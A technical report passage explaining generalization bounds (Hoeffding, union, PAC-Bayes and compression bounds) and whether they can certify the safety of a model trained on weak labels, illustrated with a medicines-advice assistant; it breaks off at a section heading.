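# Can generalization bounds certify the safety of models trained on weak feedback?

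## What a generalization bound says and what a safety guarantee needs

A generalization bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on a trained model's error rate on new inputs, computed from its performance on a sample. Such theorems belong to statistical learning theory, which grew out of work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis around 1970. Like a confidence interval, the limit holds with high probability over the choice of sample.

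However many inputs a developer tests, people will use the model on others, and a promise that it will rarely do harm has to cover those. A generalization bound uses the model's error rate on a sample to calculate a limit on its error rate on new inputs, with an explicit probability that the limit is wrong. The sample needs correct labels, which are hard to get when the model is more capable than the people or programs that check it.

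### Risk, samples and confidence

For example, an assistant that answers questions about medicines must not give dangerous advice. For each question, it drafts an answer, then either sends the draft or withholds it. An input $x$ is a question and its draft, and the correct label $y$ is "safe" or "dangerous". The assistant errs if it sends a dangerous draft or withholds a safe one. The 0-1 loss $\ell$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise.

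Suppose that questions and drafts arrive according to some probability distribution $D$, which nobody knows. The risk of a model $h$ is its expected loss on a new input from $D$; with 0-1 loss, that is its error rate. The empirical risk is the average loss on a finite sample $S$ of $m$ labelled examples:

$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\ell(h(x),y)], \qquad \hat R_S(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell(h(x_i),y_i).$$

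Nobody can observe the risk, so the theory bounds it using the empirical risk, which anyone with the labelled sample can compute. This requires assuming that the examples in the sample come independently from the same distribution as the new inputs. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls this the only unverifiable assumption in the model, and the strength of every result depends on it. Langford's example is rain forecasting, where independence is a fair approximation for days that are far apart. For the assistant, a thousand questions from one user would provide much less evidence than a thousand questions from a thousand users.

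The confidence level, written $1-\delta$, is the probability, over random draws of the sample, that the stated limit holds. At 95 per cent confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the procedure yields a false limit for at most one sample in twenty. Once the sample is drawn, the limit is either true or false, and nobody can tell which.

A bound can also be true but vacuous, meaning that it is no better than what is known without data. Examples are an error rate of at most 100 per cent, or of at most 50 per cent on a two-way choice, which coin-flipping achieves. In this report, a certificate is a bound computed for one particular model and stated with its numerical value, confidence level and assumptions.

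### A fixed model and 10,000 held-out examples

The simplest certificate is a held-out bound, which uses labelled examples that played no part in training or selecting the model, so each one is like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "error" with probability $R(h)$. The bound limits how far the observed error rate is likely to fall below $R(h)$ by chance.

Langford's derivation takes a few lines. Write $p$ for the true error rate and $k$ for a number of errors with $k/m < p$. For any $\lambda > 0$, seeing $k$ or fewer errors is the same event as seeing $e^{-\lambda \cdot \text{errors}} \ge e^{-\lambda k}$. Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity rarely exceeds its mean by much) limits the probability of that event, and independence turns the mean into a product of $m$ equal factors. Choosing the best $\lambda$ gives

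$$\Pr(\text{at most } k \text{ errors}) \;\le\; e^{-m\,\mathrm{kl}(k/m\,\|\,p)} \;\le\; e^{-2m(p-k/m)^2},$$

where $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$ measures how far apart two coins are. The last expression is Hoeffding's inequality. Setting it equal to $\delta$ and solving for $p$ yields the bound: with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(h) \;\le\; \hat R_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

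For 10,000 held-out examples at 95 per cent confidence, $\ln 20$ is about 3.0, and the square root comes to 0.0122. An assistant that made 100 errors, an empirical risk of 1 per cent, is therefore certified to have an error rate of at most 2.22 per cent. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. Confidence is much easier to increase than precision. Allowing only one false certificate in a million, instead of one in 20, widens the margin from 1.22 points to 2.63.

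Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful when errors are rare, since it allows for as much random variation as a fair coin would show. The exact calculation skips the approximations and asks for the largest error rate under which $k$ or fewer errors would still have probability at least $\delta$:

$$R(h) \;\le\; \max\Big\{p : \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}p^j(1-p)^{m-j} \ge \delta\Big\}.$$

With no errors, the sum reduces to $(1-p)^m$ and the limit is $1-\delta^{1/m}$, a closed form that *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) derives. This is very nearly $\ln(1/\delta)/m$, so the margin shrinks as $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt{m}$. The two methods compare as follows for 10,000 examples at 95 per cent confidence.

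| Errors in 10,000 | Empirical risk | Hoeffding limit | Exact binomial limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.22% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.32% | 0.17% |
| 100 | 1% | 2.22% | 1.18% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 11.22% | 10.51% |

The gain is largest at the top of the table, the part that a safety claim would have to rely on. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) recommends the exact form whenever the loss takes only the values 0 and 1. The familiar error bar of two standard deviations is a poor substitute because, as Langford shows, it has zero width after a test with no errors, which wrongly implies that a finite sample can prove a model perfect.

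The lecture notes *Basics of generalization theory* concede that an experimenter with a held-out set does not need the theory to estimate a model's error, but the held-out labels cannot be used for training. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) says that practitioners usually reserve 10 to 35 per cent of their data for testing. Langford mentions natural learning problems in which returning the held-out examples to the training set would cut the error rate from one half to zero. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) also objects that a held-out bound explains nothing, since using one amounts to observing that the model does well on unseen data because it did well on unseen data. Someone who only wants a certificate can accept that. Another kind of bound is therefore useful for certification if it gives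 a number comparable to the held-out bound with fewer labels, or with labels that training has already used.

### The price of choosing the model after seeing the data

If the developer holds out no data and puts the error rate on the training data into the same formula, the result is invalid. Hoeffding's inequality applies to each model fixed in advance, and for each such model a small share of all possible samples is misleading. Nagarajan points out that the inequality does not identify those samples, and they may differ from model to model. Because training looks for a model that does well on the sample in hand, it may find one for which that sample is misleading.

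Suppose 1,024 assistants each decide at random whether to send each draft, and all of them are tested on ten examples. Each has one chance in 1,024 of a perfect score, so there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one gets all ten right. A developer who picked an assistant with a perfect score and applied the zero-error formula would certify an error rate of at most 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, although the true rate is 50 per cent.

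The repair is the union bound, the elementary fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. Let the developer list $N$ candidate models before drawing the sample. For each one, the chance that its risk exceeds its empirical risk by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. The chance that this happens to any of them is then at most $N e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. Setting that equal to $\delta$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all $N$ models at once,

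$$R(h) \;\le\; \hat R_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Since the limit covers every model on the list, it covers whichever one training selects, regardless of method. This kind of guarantee is called uniform convergence. Choosing the model after seeing the data adds a $\ln N$ term to the bound, which has a modest effect for short lists. With 10,000 examples, choosing among 1,000 models widens the margin from 1.22 points to 2.23, and choosing among a million widens it to 2.90. The exact binomial form uses $\delta/N$ in place of $\delta$, so if the model selected from 1,000 candidates makes no errors, its error rate is certified to be at most 0.10 per cent, compared with 0.03 per cent for a single fixed model.

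The same correction applies when a developer uses held-out data to pick the best of several training runs, because those examples no longer count as held out for the chosen model. Langford gives a version of the bound that splits the allowance for failure, $\delta$, unevenly, so that models favoured in advance receive a larger share and therefore a tighter limit. PAC-Bayes theorems and description-length bounds both build on this idea.

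### A billion parameters

A neural network computes its output from a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and in principle each can take any real value. A computer stores each one in a fixed number of bits, however, so the networks of a given design form a finite list and the theorem applies. *Basics of generalization theory* makes the point with 8-bit parameters. Take a network with a billion parameters at 16 bits each, and a million labelled examples:

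$$N = 2^{16 \times 10^9}, \qquad \ln N \approx 1.11 \times 10^{10}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2 \times 10^6}} \approx 74.$$

The theorem then guarantees an error rate of at most the training error plus 7,400 percentage points. Storing each parameter in 8 bits reduces the added term to 5,300 points. To reduce it to 10 points, the developer would need about 550 billion labelled examples or a network of about 1,800 parameters.

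Replacing $\ln N$ with a more refined measure of the model class does not make the bound informative. Learning theorists use the capacity of the class, which is roughly its flexibility in fitting arbitrary samples. The best-known measure of capacity, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, also grows with the number of weights. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes the resulting bounds as vacuous for modern deep learning, where networks often fit their training data perfectly and still generalize well.

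*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) gives strong evidence that even subtler measures of capacity are large for the networks engineers actually use. The team trained an Inception network with about 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The network fitted the training images perfectly and classified 86 per cent of the test images correctly. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same network again with the same settings. It still fitted the training set perfectly, but its test accuracy was 9.8 per cent, no better than guessing. On ImageNet, which has over a million images and a thousand classes, a network reached 95 per cent accuracy on random training labels without any retuning. Training on random labels took only a little longer than training on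 the true ones.

A bound on the gap between risk and empirical risk that depends only on the network's design, the training procedure and the number of examples must also hold for the random-label run, where the gap was 90 percentage points. It therefore cannot be lower than about 90 points for the run on true labels, where the actual gap was 14. Zhang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Rademacher complexity, a capacity measure defined by how well a class can fit random labels, and conclude that it must be near its maximum of 1. Nagarajan later constructed settings in which training finds a good model but every uniform-convergence bound is vacuous. An informative bound for a large network thus has to depend on something specific to the trained model or its data, and capacity alone explains little about why such networks work.

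### Weak labels and the four links

All of these calculations treat the labels as correct. Suppose the assistant is better at pharmacology than the reviewer who grades its drafts. The reviewer is then a weak supervisor, meaning a person or model that supplies the training labels but is less capable at the task than the model being trained. The reviewer's grades are weak labels, which may be wrong in systematic ways. For example, the reviewer might pass any draft with a plausible dose and regularly overlook interactions between two drugs. The assistant, the stronger model trained on those grades, is the student. Trusted labels are labels taken as correct, and they are usually scarce and expensive. Here they might come from a panel of clinical pharmacologists with time for a few hundred drafts. A student can sometimes outperform its weak supervisor, but the question here is what anyone could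 certify about the student.

Certificates for safety decisions already exist when the labels are correct. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) certifies judges, which are models that label another model's outputs as safe or unsafe. It defines risk by comparing the judge's verdict with a ground-truth function, so every label in the certification sample is correct by assumption. The guarantee also requires that the judged model, its system prompt and the distribution of prompts it receives stay fixed between certification and use.

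Neither condition holds automatically for the medicines assistant. Certifying that it is safe requires an argument with four steps, each of which can fail in a different way.

1. From sample error to risk: the bound may be vacuous, or the examples may not be independent.
2. From weak labels to truth: the assistant may have learned the reviewer's mistakes, in which case the two agree on a dangerous draft and the sample records a success.
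3. From average error to rare harm: if one draft in a thousand is dangerous, an assistant that sends everything has a risk of only 0.1 per cent, and all of its errors are harmful.
4. From certified inputs to deployment inputs: after certification people may ask about new drugs, or word their questions so as to extract dangerous advice, and a limit on risk under the old distribution need not hold under the new one.

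## PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks

The union bound fails for a billion-parameter network because it gives every network of that design an equal share of the allowance for failure, and each share is then minute. A developer could instead give larger shares to networks that training is likely to reach, and certify a whole neighbourhood of similar networks, whose shares add up. PAC-Bayes theory, which David McAllester began in the late 1990s, combines the two ideas. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual term for guarantees that hold with high probability and up to a small error.)

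### Prior, posterior and the two bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a randomized model, which draws a network $h$ from a probability distribution $Q$ to answer each new input. The developer must fix another distribution $P$, called the prior, before seeing the sample, and chooses $Q$, called the posterior, afterward. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but $Q$ need not follow from $P$ by Bayes' rule. The bound holds even if $P$ is a poor guess.

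Write $R(Q)$ and $\hat R_S(Q)$ for the risk and empirical risk averaged over networks drawn from $Q$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\right].$$

Suppose $P$ is uniform over a list of $N$ models. If $Q$ puts all its weight on one of them, the divergence is $\ln N$, the same term as in the union bound. If $Q$ is spread evenly over $K$ of them, the divergence is $\ln(N/K)$. The bound is therefore tighter when $Q$ is spread over many equally good models than when it is concentrated on any one of them.

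McAllester's bound, in the form that Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, use, holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for all posteriors at once:

$$R(Q) \;\le\; \hat R_S(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(m/\delta)}{2(m-1)}}.$$

John Langford and Matthias Seeger's version replaces the square root with the divergence between two coins, the $\mathrm{kl}$ of the previous section:

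$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R_S(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(m/\delta)}{m-1}.$$

The empirical risk includes any extra errors that the randomness causes. The KL term grows as the posterior moves away from the prior to fit the sample. The $\ln(m/\delta)$ term, which is rarely more than about 20, grows with the confidence required. Dividing by $m-1$ makes the bound depend on the divergence per example, and not directly on the parameter count. The square-root form follows from the second form by the inequality $2(q-p)^2 \le \mathrm{kl}(q\|p)$, which is very loose when errors are rare.

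### Why the theorem holds

The proof begins with a single fixed model. Its number of errors on $m$ examples follows a binomial distribution, and a short calculation shows that each of the $m+1$ possible counts contributes at most 1 to the following average:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[e^{\,m\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R_S(h)\|R(h))}\right] \le m+1.$$

$P$ does not depend on the sample, so the two averages can be swapped and the inequality still holds after averaging over models drawn from $P$. This step would fail if the developer had used the same sample to choose $P$. By Markov's inequality, the average over $P$ is then at most $(m+1)/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

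That controls models drawn from the prior. A "change of measure" carries the result over to the posterior: for any function $\varphi$ and every $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\varphi(h)] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\big[e^{\varphi(h)}\big].$$

Setting $\varphi(h) = m\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R_S(h)\|R(h))$ and using the convexity of $\mathrm{kl}$ gives the Langford–Seeger bound with $\ln((m+1)/\delta)/m$ in place of $\ln(m/\delta)/(m-1)$. The difference is negligible. The change of measure holds for every $Q$, so the developer can choose $Q$ by any method after seeing the data.

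### Computing a certificate

Dziugaite and Roy (2017) gave the first informative certificates for networks with more parameters than training examples, in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. They used 55,000 training images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and grouped the digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, so guessing has an error rate of 50 per cent.

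1. Choose a prior. They drew random starting weights $w_0$ and took $P$ to be a Gaussian centred there, with the same variance $\lambda$ for every weight. They selected $\lambda$ later from a grid fixed in advance, and paid for the choice with a union bound.
2. Train the network in the ordinary way, to obtain weights $w$.
3. Add noise. The posterior $Q$ is a Gaussian centred on $w$, with a separate variance $s_i$ for each weight.
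4. Train on the bound. Gradient descent adjusts $w$, every $s_i$ and $\lambda$ to minimize a smooth version of McAllester's right-hand side, with fresh noise on the weights at each of 200,000 steps.
5. Estimate and invert. Nobody can compute $\hat R_S(Q)$ exactly, so they drew 150,000 networks from $Q$, put an upper confidence limit on their average training error, and solved the Langford–Seeger inequality numerically for the largest possible $R(Q)$.

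For $d$ weights, the KL term has a closed form:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\|w-w_0\|^2}{\lambda}+\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{s_i}{\lambda}-1-\ln\frac{s_i}{\lambda}\right)\right].$$

The first part of the divergence grows with the distance that training has moved the weights. The second part grows when a weight must be specified more precisely than it was in the prior. A weight that has not moved and tolerates as much noise as the prior allows adds nothing to either part, so a network with hundreds of thousands of parameters can have a modest divergence.

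Their smallest single-hidden-layer network had 471,000 parameters. Its randomized version misclassified 2.8 per cent of the training images and had a KL divergence of 5,144. The confidence term and the choice of $\lambda$ add less than 30, so the right-hand side is about $5{,}170/54{,}999 = 0.094$. McAllester's form bounds the error rate at $0.028+\sqrt{0.094/2}$, or 24.5 per cent. Inverting the binary form lowers the bound to 16.1 per cent, since $\mathrm{kl}(0.028\|0.161)=0.094$. This bound holds with 96.5 per cent confidence. The randomized network misclassified 3.4 per cent of the test images, and the bound would have been nearly that low if the KL divergence had been zero with the same training error.

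Across six networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million parameters, the certificates ranged from 16.1 to 22.3 per cent. When Dziugaite and Roy trained the 600-unit network on random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 and the bound became vacuous. The random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues rule out bounds that depend only on the network's design and the training procedure. They don't rule out this bound, because its divergence depends on the weights that training found.

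### Priors learned from part of the data

Most of the gap between 3.4 and 16.1 per cent comes from centring the prior on random weights. A developer can get a tighter bound by splitting the sample, training a network on the first part, centring the prior on that network's weights and computing the bound on the second part alone. The theorem still applies because the prior doesn't depend on the examples used to compute the bound. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) used such priors in *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* to certify an error rate of 1.55 per cent on MNIST with all ten classes.

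Picard-Weibel and colleagues object that the developer could have stopped training after the first part of the data and used the second as a held-out set. They calculated the bound this would have given at the same 96.5 per cent confidence. Four of their fourteen comparisons appear below, all for networks from *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks*. CIFAR-10 is the set of small colour images that Zhang and colleagues used.

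| Task and network | PAC-Bayes certificate | Held-out bound | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 2.79% | 2.24% | 2.02% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.55% | 1.20% | 1.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, half the data for the prior | 29.01% | 25.83% | 25.18% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 70% for the prior | 16.67% | 15.60% | 14.90% |

The held-out bound was tighter in thirteen of the fourteen cases. Its values are projections, calculated with the binary formula by assuming that the network errs on the reserved examples at the rate in the last column. The margins are wide enough that this assumption hardly affects the comparison. Picard-Weibel and colleagues add that a tight certificate usually requires a prior with little variance, which keeps the posterior almost identical to the prior, so the second stage learns very little.

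They also prove that this dependence on the prior is hard to avoid. For most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best certificate that any posterior can achieve depends only on how training error is distributed among models drawn from the prior. They calculate that, for a common variant due to Olivier Catoni, certifying 1.5 per cent error from 60,000 examples requires a prior that gives a probability of at least $5.3\times10^{-12}$ to models with a training error below 1.65 per cent. Even a prior whose models all sort the digits perfectly into 20 equal clusters, two for each digit, and then label each cluster at random gives such models a probability of only about $10^{-20}$, which is too low. A prior chosen without data therefore has to encode knowledge about which networks will do well, as priors based on code length attempt to do.

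The case for learned priors is stronger when data are scarce. Kim and colleagues studied model merging, which averages the weights of several fine-tuned versions of one base model and learns only the averaging coefficients. The prior and posterior are then distributions over a handful of numbers, however large the models are. With 100 labelled examples, they merged seven variants of an 88-million-parameter image model, none of which had been trained on the target task. On MNIST, one merged model had a test error of 14.9 per cent and a certificate of 34.5 per cent. A method with a separate coefficient for each layer gave vacuous bounds until they used the bound as the training objective, which produced a certificate of 53.2 per cent on MNIST. Also learning a prior from half the examples lowered the certificate to 30.9 per cent, with a test error of 11.7 per cent. For merges with one coefficient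 per model, learning the prior from half the data usually gave a better certificate than training on half and holding out the rest.

These numbers are still far from a safety guarantee. With 100 examples, the confidence term alone widens McAllester's bound by about 20 points, as the results for an unmodified Mistral-7B language model show. A few thousand examples brought the certificates for the image models to within 5 points of the training error. Kim and colleagues also count any limit below 100 per cent as informative, even though some of their language tasks have only two possible answers. On one of these, which asks whether a set of directions leads back to the starting point, the merged Mistral model has a certificate of 58.4 per cent, which doesn't show that it does better than random guessing, with its expected error of 50 per cent.

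The developer of the medicines assistant could realistically get a hundred trusted labels from pharmacologists. A PAC-Bayes prior can be learned from any data independent of the sample used to compute the bound, so the developer could train the prior on the reviewer's weak labels and compute the certificate from the pharmacologists' labels. A certificate computed from the reviewer's labels alone would bound only how often the assistant departs from the reviewer's grades.

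### Explanation and its limits

Defenders of generalization bounds reply that they want bounds to explain generalization as well as give tighter numbers. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) object, as Nagarajan does, that held-out tests give little insight into why an algorithm generalizes. A good bound would predict how algorithms behave across many conditions and help engineers design new algorithms. Dziugaite and Roy also wanted an explanation, and their small divergences are evidence that ordinary training ends in wide regions of good networks. The argument is weaker for learned priors, because the bound then doesn't explain why the prior itself does well on unseen data.

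Gastpar and colleagues then prove that no bound computed from the trained model and its training set alone can be tight in every case. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a class of models, and call a distribution realizable if some model in $\mathcal{H}$ makes no errors on it. The class is $(\varepsilon,\delta,m)$-estimable if there is a function $\mathcal{E}$ such that, for every learning algorithm $A$ and every realizable distribution,

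$$\big|\mathcal{E}(A(S),S) - R(A(S))\big| < \varepsilon$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over samples $S$ of size $m$. Their first theorem concerns overparameterized settings. A finite collection of realizable distributions is $(\alpha,\beta,m)$-overparameterized if no algorithm achieves a risk below $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\beta$, when nature picks a distribution uniformly from the collection and then draws the sample. In any such setting, with 0-1 loss, $\mathcal{H}$ is not $(\alpha/2,\beta/2,m)$-estimable.

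The second theorem puts numbers on this. Let $\mathcal{H}$ have a large Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension $d$, meaning that $d$ is the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. Then for every $m \le d/2$, $\mathcal{H}$ is not

$$\left(\tfrac{d-m}{4d}-o(1),\ \tfrac12-o(1),\ m\right)\text{-estimable},$$

where the $o(1)$ terms vanish as $d$ grows. At $m=d/2$ the first number is one eighth. So whatever formula a theorist proposes, there is an algorithm and a realizable distribution for which it misses the true risk by about 12.5 points or more, roughly half the time.

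Suppose a model fits all $m$ training labels. Its predictions may match the true labels on every input, giving a risk of zero, or they may be random guesses on the $d-m$ inputs outside the sample, giving a risk of about $(d-m)/2d$. The formula uses the same model and sample in both cases, so it gives the same value and must be wrong in at least one of them by at least half the difference between the two risks.

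Giving the formula a full description of the learning algorithm helps less than one might hope. In the third theorem, $\mathcal{H}=\mathcal{H}_0\cup\mathcal{H}_1$, and an $(\alpha,\beta,m)$-overparameterized collection of $T$ distributions consists of $T_0$ that are realizable by $\mathcal{H}_0$ and $T_1$ that are realizable by $\mathcal{H}_1$. Samples from a random member of each group have a total variation distance of at most $1-\gamma$, so nobody can reliably tell the groups apart. Then no algorithm both learns the first group to error $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$ and is $\big(\tfrac{\alpha-\varepsilon}{2},\eta,m\big)$-estimable, where

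$$\eta=\frac{1}{2}\left[\gamma-1+(\beta-\delta)\,\frac{T}{T_1}\right].$$

An algorithm that does well on some problems thus produces samples and models from which nobody can reliably tell whether it has done well.

A bound can still be valid, and tight for a given network, despite these results. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers don't think a bound needs to be tight in every case, since anyone can check whether it is tight for the model in hand. But they recommend that anyone proposing a new bound specify the distributions or algorithms for which it is meant to be tight. The theorems don't apply to held-out bounds, because those use examples outside the training set.

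### From the randomized network to the fixed one

A developer normally deploys one network with fixed weights, and the PAC-Bayes certificate does not cover it. The certificate bounds the average error over networks drawn from $Q$, and since $Q$ is continuous, any single network has probability zero. In principle, the network at the centre of $Q$ could err on every input while the average stayed at 3 per cent. In the experiment above, the fixed network, as first trained, had a test error of 1.8 per cent, against 3.4 per cent for the randomized one, but these figures were measured on held-out data and do not follow from the theorem.

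One remedy is to deploy the randomized network itself. The medicines assistant might then send a draft on Monday and withhold the same draft on Tuesday. A majority vote over many draws gives steadier answers. On a two-way choice the vote errs only where at least half of the draws err, so its risk is at most twice $R(Q)$, or 32.2 per cent in the worked case. The developer could also draw one network from $Q$ and freeze it. The proof above then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over both the sample and the draw,

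$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R_S(h)\|R(h)\big)\le \frac{1}{m}\left[\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{m+1}{\delta}\right].$$

The log ratio averages to the KL divergence, so the penalty is similar. The certified network is still a noisy copy of the one the developer trained.

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, claim to certify the trained networks themselves. They divide the input space into 200 regions and add to the training error a term that depends only on how many training examples fall in each region. For 30 networks trained on ImageNet, with up to 645 million parameters, the resulting upper limits on the error rate range from about 30 to 56 per cent. But the theorem cannot be correct for trained models. With their simplest partition, the added term is 36.65 percentage points whatever the network's weights. The ImageNet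 network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels had a training error of about 5 per cent, so the formula would certify an error rate of at most 42 per cent. Its true error rate on new random labels is 99.9 per cent. The proof conditions on the trained model and then wrongly treats the training examples as still independent of it.

Two papers from October 2026 try to reduce the dependence on weights in other ways. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) gives error bounds of 8.8 to 9.4 per cent for convolutional networks on MNIST with up to 4.2 million parameters and test errors of 0.8 to 1.0 per cent. These bounds barely change with network size, but they are more than five times the 1.55 per cent achieved with a learned prior in 2021. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) certifies a fixed network through a stand-in that classifies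 each input by its nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation. The calculation uses held-out error, the agreement between the two models, and the stability of training, which is how little the trained network would change if one training example were different. The method therefore needs labels beyond those used in training, and avoiding that need is the main attraction of PAC-Bayes.

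## Compression bounds and large language models

Compression bounds use a prior chosen without data, based on the guess that networks that perform well have short descriptions. The developer fixes an encoding for models, then trains and compresses a network by any method. The bound includes a penalty that depends on the size of the compressed file, so a network with a billion parameters can have no larger a penalty than one with a few thousand if it compresses to a file of the same size. The bound also covers a single network with fixed weights, so the developer doesn't have to deploy a randomized one.

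### From file size to a certificate

The code assigns each model $h$ a string of bits, and the length of that string is the model's description length, $L(h)$. In a prefix code, no model's string is the beginning of another's, so a decoder can tell where each description ends. As Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, every such code satisfies Kraft's inequality:

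$$\sum_h 2^{-L(h)} \le 1.$$

To see why, suppose we toss a fair coin repeatedly and record the results as bits. The chance that the bits begin with the string for $h$ is $2^{-L(h)}$. The sequence cannot begin with the strings of two different models, so these chances add up to at most 1.

A prefix code therefore gives a prior, $P(h)=2^{-L(h)}$, and the developer can use it to divide the allowance for failure. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, prove the resulting bound in the same way as the union bound, but with unequal shares. For a loss that varies within a range of width $\Delta$, they set Hoeffding's limit, $e^{-2mt^2/\Delta^2}$, equal to the model's share, $\delta\,2^{-L(h)}$, and solve for the margin $t$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all models at once,

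$$R(h) \;\le\; \hat R_S(h) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Each extra bit halves the prior and adds $\ln 2$, about 0.69, to the complexity term. The complexity term is also the KL term of a PAC-Bayes bound whose posterior puts all its weight on $h$. Ordinary compressed files don't form a prefix code, because decoding them also requires the position where the file ends, so Lotfi and colleagues add $2\ln L(h)$ to the numerator.

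With a million labelled examples and 0-1 loss, a model whose description takes about 29,000 bits (3.6 kilobytes) incurs a penalty of 10 percentage points. The penalty is 8.3 points at 20,000 bits and 5.9 points at 10,000 bits. Compressing a model's description from 20,000 bits to 10,000 therefore improves the certificate as long as the training error rises by less than 2.4 points.

Compression does not improve the bound for a network that has merely memorized its sample. Fewer than $2^{L+1}$ models have descriptions of $L$ bits or less, and each of them fits only one of the $2^m$ possible ways to label $m$ examples "safe" or "dangerous". If the labels are assigned by coin toss, a model that fits them all will almost certainly need a description of about $m$ bits or more. The penalty is then at least $\sqrt{(\ln 2)/2}$, or about 59 percentage points, so the bound is correctly vacuous.

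The decoder can contain anything the developer fixed before drawing the sample, without adding to the length of the file. That includes the network's design, its random starting weights and even a complete pretrained model, in which case the file only has to describe how fine-tuning changed that model. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) traces the use of compression for neural networks to work by Arora and colleagues in 2018 and by Zhou and colleagues in 2019, before anyone applied it to language models. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies the same theorem to AI research agents that repeatedly consult one validation set. If the set affects the final model only through a message from a list fixed in advance, the penalty depends on the number of messages on the list, not on the number of experiments.

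### Whole documents

A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits per token. A model that gives equal probability to each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens has a loss of 15.62 bits per token, so any upper bound on the loss above that is vacuous.

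The description-length bound does not apply to this loss directly. Tokens in the same document are not independent, and the loss has no upper limit, since a model might give the actual next token a probability close to zero. Lotfi and colleagues dealt with the first problem by treating each document as one example. For the second, they mixed the model's predictions with a small share $\alpha$ of uniform guessing:

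$$p_h(x_i\mid x_{<i}) = (1-\alpha)\,p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i}) + \alpha/V,$$

where $V$ is the number of possible tokens and $x_{<i}$ is the text before token $i$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the loss on any token is at most 18.9 bits, and smoothing adds at most 0.15 bits to it.

The file had to be tiny because there are far fewer documents than tokens. Lotfi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter network with GPT-2's architecture from scratch, using a method they call SubLoRA. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, keeps a network's weights fixed and trains a few small matrices whose products are added to them. SubLoRA computes the entries of those matrices from a short list of numbers $w$, through a fixed random projection. A random seed reproduces the starting weights and the projection, so the file has to contain only $w$ and a few settings. They tried lists of 5,000 to 200,000 numbers, rounded each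 number to one of 11 or 17 levels, and gave the more common levels shorter codes.

The best bound certified a loss of at most 12.12 bits per token. Another certified that the model's most likely next token would be wrong at most 96.4 per cent of the time, compared with 99.99 per cent for guessing. These were the first informative bounds for language model pretraining, and they hold for new documents from the same source, with new contexts. But they apply to the compressed and smoothed model, which had a loss of 10.53 bits per token on validation text and often wrote ungrammatical sentences. The same network trained in the ordinary way had a loss of 4.35 bits, but its bound was a vacuous 70.76 bits.

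Fine-tuning gave a more useful bound, because the decoder can include the pretrained model. Lotfi and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 with SubLoRA on QQP, a task with two possible answers, and certified an error rate of at most 35.3 per cent. When they started from random weights, the bound was 71.7 per cent.

### Tokens as examples

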